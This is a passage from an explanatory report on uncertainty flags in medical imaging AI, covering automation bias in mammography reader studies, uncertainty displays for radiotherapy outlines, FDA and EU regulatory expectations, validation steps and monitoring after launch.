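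On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (about 10 cancers) to 39% with the AI (5 or 6). Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations with the AI, 0.44 per second against 0.47. Taib's explanation, quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, is that readers searched less and paused less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

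In the invented example from the first section, clinicians normally caught half of the errors they looked at, so they would miss 40 of the 80 errors without flags. If their catch rate on unflagged scans fell in the same proportion as in Chen's study, from 71% to 39%, they would catch about 27% of the errors on those scans. With good flags, which mark 60 of the errors, they would still miss only about 20. With poor flags, which mark 30, they would miss about 39, almost as many as with no flags.

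False alarms did less harm. On the 14 mammograms that the AI marked wrongly, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The score that the software shows with each mark may explain this improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks scored between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall that woman when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, as the absence of any mark did for the missed cancers.

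Other experiments confirm that readers follow wrong advice, and that experience protects them only partly. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A good flagging system would build trust the same way, because most of its unflagged answers are right.

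Heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the AI may make radiologists less likely to follow its wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the wrong one in 36% of the altered cases. With heat maps, this fell to 18%, but the heat maps came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so familiarity may account for some of the drop. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a randomised study in which explanations did not reduce the harm from biased predictions.

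Research on showing readers the certainty of a prediction has a similar gap. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested a certainty display for breast lesions, but only together with a heat map, so the effect of the certainty display alone is unknown.

Chen's group included AI errors in nearly half of the test cases, so the study measures the harm from an error rather than the average effect of using AI. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a test in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at regions that contained lesions.

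Readers can also be sceptical of software's opinions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after an AI system or another person had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

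In some workflows, clinicians never see unflagged cases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested one in which ophthalmologists did not review images the AI classified as negative. Sensitivity fell significantly for diabetic eye disease and for macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. A more cautious threshold recovered part of the loss for diabetic eye disease with few extra reviews, but it recovered little for macular degeneration despite adding far more reviews. The paper suggests also referring uncertain cases. That could catch borderline false negatives but not confident ones.

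### Showing uncertainty on an outline

Clinicians who edit outlines have different needs, because they look at every scan anyway and want to finish sooner. Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, interviewed 16 radiation oncologists and therapists at four hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands. All four hospitals already used automatic outlining, but most participants had not come across uncertainty estimates. They scored ten possible displays from 0 to 5. These are seven of the average scores:

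| Display | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outline drawn in green where the model is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole structure | 3.23 |
| Outline coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous uncertainty map around the outline | 3.11 |
| Green or red light for each slice, with radiation dose lines | 1.79 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 |

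Many participants said they had a "binary mind" and that a percentage left too much room for interpretation. They worried that colleagues would read the same number differently unless everyone agreed on a cut-off. A red and green display needs a cut-off too, but the software applies it out of view, so a clinician can't see that a green edge was almost red.

In discussions at several of the hospitals, participants proposed showing a single light for the whole structure first, and a detailed outline only if the light is red. This would save the most time because nobody would have to scroll through the slices of a green structure, but nobody would see the errors in it either. The participants only estimated how much time each display would save.

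In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists at a Swedish hospital corrected automatic outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again, this time with a coloured uncertainty map that they could fade in and out over the scan. The map showed how much ten separately trained networks disagreed at each voxel, so the uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble, not dropout.

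The median time per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes for one oncologist, from 7 to 6 for another, and from 6 to 4 for a third. The fourth only estimated the time, and gave 7 minutes in both rounds. Saving minutes matters when the patient is lying on the treatment table, as in the Uppsala prostate study. But the round with the map always came second, so practice may have contributed to the saving.

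For the prostate, the map mainly affected the areas where the networks agreed, and the oncologists changed 50% fewer voxels there than they had without it. The team had expected it to draw the oncologists' attention to uncertain areas. For the rectum there was no clear pattern. In one patient's prostate, an oncologist's corrected outline was much closer to the automatic one in the second round (Dice score 0.98) than in the first (0.91).

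It is unclear whether this made the outlines better or worse, because the study measured how far the oncologists departed from the automatic outline, not whether the result was right. The automatic outlines were already good, so many of the abandoned edits may have been trivial. If some would have corrected real errors, the map saved time but made the treatment plan worse. One oncologist warned that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. The oncologist who found the map unhelpful was nevertheless the one whose ratings changed most when it was on the screen.

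Clinicians also want to be able to turn such displays off. In interviews for *Report on AI-Infused Contouring Workflows for Adaptive Proton Therapy* (2022), they repeatedly asked for as little clutter as possible around the outlines, and the report lists an off switch as a requirement. Turning off an uncertainty map keeps it from causing automation bias, but the clinician can then no longer use it to find errors.

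### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many turn out to be false. It is a likely problem for uncertainty flags because most of them can be false alarms, as with the hippocampus tools in the first section. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to measure whether reviewers start dismissing flags after months of use.

There is some evidence that marks slow reading. In Chen's study, as AuntMinnie reports, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Some of that difference may come from the images, because a mammogram with many suspicious areas takes longer to read anyway. Chen's group advised suppliers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. That requires a better model or a better score, because changing the threshold alone reduces missed cancers only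 by adding marks.

False alarms can also make clinicians distrust the software as a whole. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes this as the opposite of automation bias, and notes that the same radiologist may move from distrust to over-reliance as the software becomes familiar. It cites a 2024 survey of European radiologists in which 47% expected AI to increase their reporting workload.

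The review also describes a design that interrupts less. The radiologist reads the scan and writes the report, the software compares the report with its own findings, and an alert appears only if they differ. The software therefore doesn't influence the radiologist's first reading. This design suits confident predictions better than uncertain ones, because an undecided model has no finding to compare with the report.

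### When the reviewer is unsure too

The retina studies suggested that specialists may do worse than usual on the cases a model refers to them. Bondi's experiment measured such an effect. Without seeing the model's guess, participants were right on 66% of the photographs the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. By contrast, the volunteers who originally labelled the collection were individually right on about 96% of ordinary images.

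Reviewers can also be unsure about tumour outlines. Experts disagree with each other, and *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours using eye-tracking and image-derived features* notes that one person's repeated outlines of a diffuse tumour can differ substantially. The treatment plan still needs a single line. After a reviewer redraws a flagged edge, the software treats the new line as settled, although the reviewer may have been as unsure as the model. Eighteen medical professionals in Switzerland rated the usefulness of marking uncertainty on hand-drawn outlines at a median of 8 out of 10.

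A hospital can improve its chances of getting such cases right by asking for another scan, or for a second reader as in the Dutch simulation, instead of only asking one person to look again. These steps take more time than a single review, and any estimate of the time that flags save should include that extra time.

### From the laboratory to live practice

The experiments above used past cases or written descriptions, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Errors were also much more common than in a clinic. Pesapane's team made 30% of the recommendations wrong, and Dratsch's made 12 of the last 40 wrong. If a real system is wrong in one case in a hundred, fewer patients are exposed to its errors, but readers may be less alert when one appears. The effect in practice could therefore be smaller or larger than in these studies.

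Live breast screening programmes give more reassuring results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reviews three of them:

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 screens, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, national programme | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sweden, MASAI trial | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Germany, PRAIM study | 5.7 | 6.7 |

Recalls did not increase in Germany, and in Denmark they fell by about a fifth. In the Swedish trial, about 90% of the examinations went to one reader with AI support instead of two readers. If readers became careless when the software marked nothing, and the harm outweighed the software's benefits, detection should have fallen. But these programmes tested AI support as a whole, not uncertainty flags. A higher detection rate can also hide some extra misses, because a cancer that both the software and the reader overlook is not counted until it causes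 symptoms or shows up at a later screening.

Live use of AI can also shift radiologists' work from reading images to resolving disagreements. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that this halved the number of independent readings and found about as many cancers, but 38% more cases needed arbitration because the two readings disagreed.

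## What must be shown before and after such a system enters care?

A company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell imaging software with uncertainty flags. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. The most detailed US advice on such software is the FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance is not binding, so a company can take another route if it meets the legal requirements.

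The evidence FDA expects depends on how a product reaches the market. A company can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device with no such equivalent can go through a De Novo request, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

### What FDA asks about uncertainty

In the draft, FDA says that "Information on the uncertainty of device outputs is also important" because it helps reviewers interpret them. The advice that follows is about repeatability (whether the same operator and device get a similar result from the same patient twice) and reproducibility (whether different operators and devices do). Elsewhere in the draft, uncertainty mostly means the margin of error around an accuracy figure from a study, whereas MC dropout estimates how unsure the model is about one patient. The draft comes closest to covering per-patient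 uncertainty where it advises that a device's public summary describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions" and any other applicable measure of uncertainty. FDA does not specify how a company should compute or test such a measure.

Dropout is random, so the same scan can be flagged on one run and not on the next. Fixing the random seed can hide this problem, because rerunning a stored scan then always gives the same flag. A better test would be to scan some patients twice within a few minutes and rerun each scan with several seeds. The FDA suggests summarising such studies with the standard deviation of the model's score, but a hospital would learn more from the share of patients whose flag changes.

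FDA also recommends that the labelling, including the instructions for use, explain what the output means and any extra measure or picture that gives it context, which would include an uncertainty map. The agency warns that poorly designed explanatory displays "could also significantly mislead users" and wants companies to test them with their intended users. The Swedish prostate study in the previous section shows why this testing matters. Oncologists who saw an uncertainty map changed fewer voxels, but nobody measured whether their outlines were better.

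The draft lists alert thresholds among the settings that users may be able to change. The company should explain who can change them, whether a change applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network, and how a user can tell which setting is active. The labelling should give the device's performance at each setting, including for subgroups. For a flagging system, it would show how many errors remain in the unflagged scans when the software flags 10%, 20% or 30% of scans, and which patients they affect.

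Performance estimates for small subgroups may still be imprecise, because FDA doesn't expect a study to include enough patients to prove performance in every subgroup unless the company makes a specific claim about one. But FDA also cautions that telling users about a serious risk to some patients may not be enough to control it. In the chest tube example, a warning that the flags often miss untreated fluid around the lung would still leave clinicians without a way to find the patients who were missed.

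### Cases that drop out of the test

FDA's most useful advice for uncertainty flags was written about quality filters, which some products use to reject poor images before the model reads them. The rejected images may be the difficult ones, in which case leaving them out makes the model look more accurate. FDA gives the example of two phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. The app with the stricter filter gets better results because its model receives fewer difficult images.

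Uncertainty flags can make one product seem more accurate than another that uses the same model. Suppose the model gets 80 of 1,000 scans wrong. The first product flags 200 scans containing 60 of the errors, so it is right on 97.5% of the rest. The second flags 400 scans containing 70 of the errors, so it is right on 98.3% of the rest. The second product seems better, but it sends twice as many scans to clinicians.

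FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis with all of them counted as errors. For the first product above, this would lower accuracy from 97.5% to 78%. That is harsher than necessary for uncertainty flags, because the model still produces an answer for each flagged scan, which a study can check. The company can report the model's accuracy on all 1,000 scans (92%), along with the flag rate and the errors among the unflagged scans.

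### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software that performs repeatably and reliably for its intended purpose. A manufacturer using random dropout masks would have to show that whether a patient's case is flagged doesn't depend too much on chance.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical software that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires makers to give users information including the system's accuracy and known limits, and Article 15 requires them to state the accuracy in the system's instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. None of these articles requires a confidence figure for each patient. The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August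 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

### Devices that can decline to answer

Some authorised devices already withhold a result in some cases. IDx-DR, which FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the photographs, reports insufficient image quality when the photographs are not good enough. Similarly, the fictional product in FDA's draft, which looks for "Disease X" in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), shows an error message if a recording fails its quality checks.

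An "insufficient quality" result describes the input image, so it can't replace a flag on uncertain predictions, though a system could use both. A sharp photograph of an ambiguous eye would pass a quality check, and a model can make a confident prediction from a blurred photograph.

There is no well-known example of an authorised imaging device that uses MC dropout to produce its flags, and a hospital may not be able to tell from public documents whether a device does. FDA recommends that the public summary state the class of model, such as a convolutional network, and describe the confidence of its predictions, but a company could do both without mentioning dropout. The hospital would have to ask the supplier how the device computes its confidence score.

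### The order of testing

A supplier could test a dropout-based flagging system in seven steps, each of which answers a different question.

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Lock the model and its dropout settings | Is the tested system the one that patients will get? |
| Choose the threshold on separate cases | Which scans should the software flag? |
| Test on scans from several other hospitals | How many errors go unflagged, and in which patients? |
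| Compare with the softmax score | Are the extra passes worth their cost? |
| Run a reader study | Do clinicians make fewer mistakes with the flags? |
| Run a silent trial | Does the system behave the same way on live scans? |
| Run a prospective trial | Are patients better off? |

The supplier has to lock the network's weights and every other setting that affects the dropout score: the dropout rate, the layers that use dropout, the number of passes, the rule for random seeds, the uncertainty formula and the method for reducing an uncertainty map to one number. Changing any of these can change which scans the same threshold flags. FDA wants companies to disclose every difference between the tested and released versions, and recommends that studies record which version produced each patient's result.

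FDA reserves the word "validation" for the final test of whether a device does what it should. In machine learning, "validation" often means using cases to adjust a model or choose a threshold, which FDA calls tuning. If a supplier says that it validated its flags on 500 cases, a hospital needs to ask whether those cases were used for tuning or for the final test.

Model developers should not see the test cases, and FDA recommends fixing the study protocol and the analysis before the test starts. Suppose a supplier tests 20 combinations of score and threshold on 300 unflagged cases and reports only the best. If each combination has a true error rate of 2% among unflagged cases, there is up to a 70% chance that the best will show two errors or fewer, an observed rate below 1%.

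FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and suggests at least three US sites in different regions. It also wants results broken down by age, sex, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. For a flagging system, the important result in each group is the error rate among the unflagged cases.

An average over the sites could hide a serious problem. Suppose three hospitals test the software:

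| Hospital | Scans | Flagged | Errors among unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) |
| B | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| C | 500 | 50 (10%) | 27 of 450 (6.0%) |
| All | 3,500 | 650 (19%) | 51 of 2,850 (1.8%) |

The overall error rate meets a 2% limit, but the software is unsafe at hospital C, which has the highest error rate and the lowest flag rate. If its uncertainty estimates had tracked its errors, it would have flagged a larger share of scans there than at the other hospitals.

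FDA generally does not accept an average without a confidence interval as the main result. In its fictional example of a heart device, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had to be at least 75%. For the error rate among unflagged cases, the upper end matters. Two errors in 300 unflagged cases is a rate of 0.7%, but the interval extends to about 2.4%, so that test could not support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

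The FDA also asks companies to describe the uncertainty in the reference labels, including how much clinicians disagree. Without this, it is hard to tell whether an unflagged error is a mistake by the model or a faulty label.

The FDA recommends comparing a diagnostic device with a clinician, another device or standard care on the same patients. It doesn't ask for a comparison with a simpler uncertainty score such as softmax. In studies of diagnosis, softmax scores from an ordinary run often ranked errors about as well as many dropout passes did, so a hospital has good reason to request this comparison and may have to do so itself. The supplier should use the same network and flag rate for both scores, and compute softmax with 64-bit numbers to avoid the rounding problem that Jaeger and colleagues found. For segmentation, a fair comparison also includes the size of the structure and a separate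 network trained to predict the Dice score, since both competed well in earlier tests.

Reader studies are usually the main evidence for imaging software that helps a clinician decide, because the FDA wants to see how the clinician and the software perform together. A study that only compares readers without the software to readers who see both its predictions and its uncertainty flags cannot separate the effect of the flags from the effect of the predictions. It needs a third arm in which readers see the predictions without the flags.

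The right test also depends on what happens to unflagged cases. If the software clears them with no human check, only its performance on those cases matters. If a clinician still reads them, the study has to measure how often that clinician catches the software's confident mistakes. That rate could be much lower than the clinician's usual rate, as it was for the readers in Nottingham when the software marked nothing.

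In a silent trial, the software processes live scans but no clinician sees the results. The trial can reveal problems with the hospital's data feed or scanner settings that testing on stored, hand-picked scans would not. It also shows how many flags staff would have to handle on a busy day.

Before full use, each hospital tries FDA's fictional product on some of its patients for one month, or tests it on the hospital's past data. One month may be too short for a rare disease. In a programme that screens 2,000 women a month and finds cancer in 7 per 1,000, the month would include about 14 cancers. Even if the software confidently missed 5% of all cancers, there would be about a 49% chance of no such miss that month. The hospital would also have to wait for further tests, and for cancers that appear later, before it knew which answers were wrong.

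A prospective trial puts the whole workflow into use and measures what happens to patients. FDA refers researchers to three sets of reporting guidelines: SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, CONSORT-AI for reports of finished trials, and DECIDE-AI for early, small-scale use of decision support in real care. Under CONSORT-AI, a report should state which version of the algorithm the trial used and how it handled poor-quality inputs. A trial of uncertainty flags would also need to report the flag rate, the threshold, the reviewers' changes to flagged cases, and the errors found later in unflagged ones.

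### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening has the best prospective evidence for using software to decide how much attention a scan gets. The Swedish trial described in the previous section randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score, and one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms while two read the highest-risk ones. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include overlooked cancers that a detection rate can miss. In the final results, published in 2026, interval cancers were no more common with AI support than with ordinary double reading.

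The Swedish score is an estimate of how likely cancer is. Flagging by uncertainty treats the same mammograms differently:

| Mammogram | Triage by risk, as in Sweden | Triage by uncertainty, as in the Dutch simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Software is sure there is no cancer | One radiologist | Software alone |
| Software is undecided | One or two radiologists, depending on the score | Two radiologists |
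| Software is sure there is cancer | Two radiologists | Software alone recalls the woman |

A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so the trial can't show that it is safe to leave confident cases to software. The German programme comes closer to triage by uncertainty. Its software marked mammograms that it found clearly unsuspicious, warned radiologists who were about to clear a highly suspicious one, and left the rest unmarked. But radiologists still read them all. They could also choose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the programme was not a randomised comparison.

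Neither programme used dropout to produce its scores. The dropout studies in earlier sections used previously collected scans, so their evidence stops well before the last two steps of the testing sequence. The screening trials show the remaining steps are feasible, at least where a hospital network can follow up tens of thousands of patients.

### When a new threshold makes a new device

A threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another, so suppliers will want to change thresholds after launch. Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally need a new submission to FDA. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a supplier can avoid this by planning changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. FDA reviews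 it with the original device.

The US law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) summarises how this works. If a change is on the plan's list and the company follows the planned method exactly, it records the change in its quality system and needs no new submission. Any other change falls under the ordinary rules and usually requires a new submission. A company that departs from its plan may be selling a device that breaks the law.

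Applied to uncertainty flags, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A hospital switches between thresholds that FDA reviewed with the device | A change of setting, with no new version |
| The maker releases a new threshold for a new scanner, exactly as its plan describes | A new version, with no new submission |
| The maker goes from 20 passes to 100, which the plan doesn't cover | A new version, and probably a new submission |
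| A hospital uses a threshold outside the reviewed range | Use that FDA has not reviewed |

A new version needs a new unique device identifier, the code on a medical device's label that identifies it. Hospitals should store this identifier with every result, because otherwise nobody can later work out which threshold a missed case had passed.

FDA's earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, gives more detail on what a plan should contain. The company should set the pass mark for each change beforehand and test the change on data kept apart from training and tuning. If the change fails and the company can't fix the problem, it has to record the failure and leave the change out. A plan for a new threshold might require an error rate below 1% among unflagged cases, with 95% confidence, and a flag rate of no more than 25%. By the calculation in the section on thresholds, showing that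 error rate would take about 475 unflagged cases with at most one error.

The company should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, because small changes could add up to a large one. If the rules allow each update to add 0.3 percentage points to the rate of unflagged errors, four updates could raise it from 1.0% to 2.2% even though each one passed its test.

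### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring is especially important when software handles cases with little human involvement. FDA warns in its 2025 draft that users may be less likely to notice a fall in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process. This applies to unflagged scans, which are left unflagged so that people can spend less time on them. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official who works on digital health, has presented the agency's view that AI needs monitoring where hospitals use it.

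The FDA does not usually require a monitoring plan for a device cleared through 510(k), although the company must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA may require a plan for a whole device type through De Novo classification, or for a single device as a condition of premarket approval. A hospital that buys a 510(k) device therefore can't assume that the supplier is looking for cases the system failed to flag.

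The flag rate is the cheapest thing to monitor, and simple statistics can separate a real change from chance. If the expected rate is p and the hospital processes n scans a month, the typical chance variation is:

standard deviation of the flag rate = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the expected flag rate is 20% and the system reads 1,000 scans a month, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is 1.3 percentage points. A monthly rate more than three standard deviations from the expected rate, below about 16% or above about 24%, deserves investigation. For a single scanner that produces 100 scans a month, the limits widen to 8% and 32%, so a problem with one machine could take several months to show. Unusually low rates deserve investigation as much as high ones, because some kinds of image damage lowered dropout uncertainty scores while errors rose.

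The hospital also needs random checks of unflagged cases, but these checks are slow to reveal a change. Suppose 2.5% of unflagged scans contain an error and the rate then doubles to 5%. An expert who reads 50 a month would expect 1.25 errors a month before the change and 2.5 after it, a difference too small to notice. Over six months, the expected numbers are 7.5 and 15, a much clearer difference, but by then the hospital has used the worse system for half a year. Reading 300 scans in the first month would show this difference five months earlier.

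FDA's fictional heart device calculates its own performance every six months and emails the hospital and the supplier if the result falls outside the expected range. This calculation requires correct answers to compare against, which the hospital may not have. Patients with a positive result are more likely to get a follow-up test, while those the software confidently clears may get none. Performance figures based only on patients with follow-up tests could therefore look good while the software misses disease in the rest. A hospital can find some of these missed cases by tracing patients who later received a diagnosis that an unflagged scan should have shown.

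A software or hardware update calls for an immediate check, and so does a new scanner. After an update, staff can rerun a fixed set of stored scans and compare the new flags with the old ones. Fixing the random seed helps because any differences beyond tiny rounding changes must then come from the update. Stored scans can't show the effect of a new scanner, so the hospital would need new scans from that machine, labeled by experts.

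FDA also lists changes in users' behaviour among the things to monitor. The software could record how often reviewers change a flagged result and how long they spend on it. If the share they change falls from 30% to 5%, the model may have started flagging the wrong cases, or reviewers may have stopped checking flagged cases carefully. A second expert could reread some of the flagged cases to find out which.
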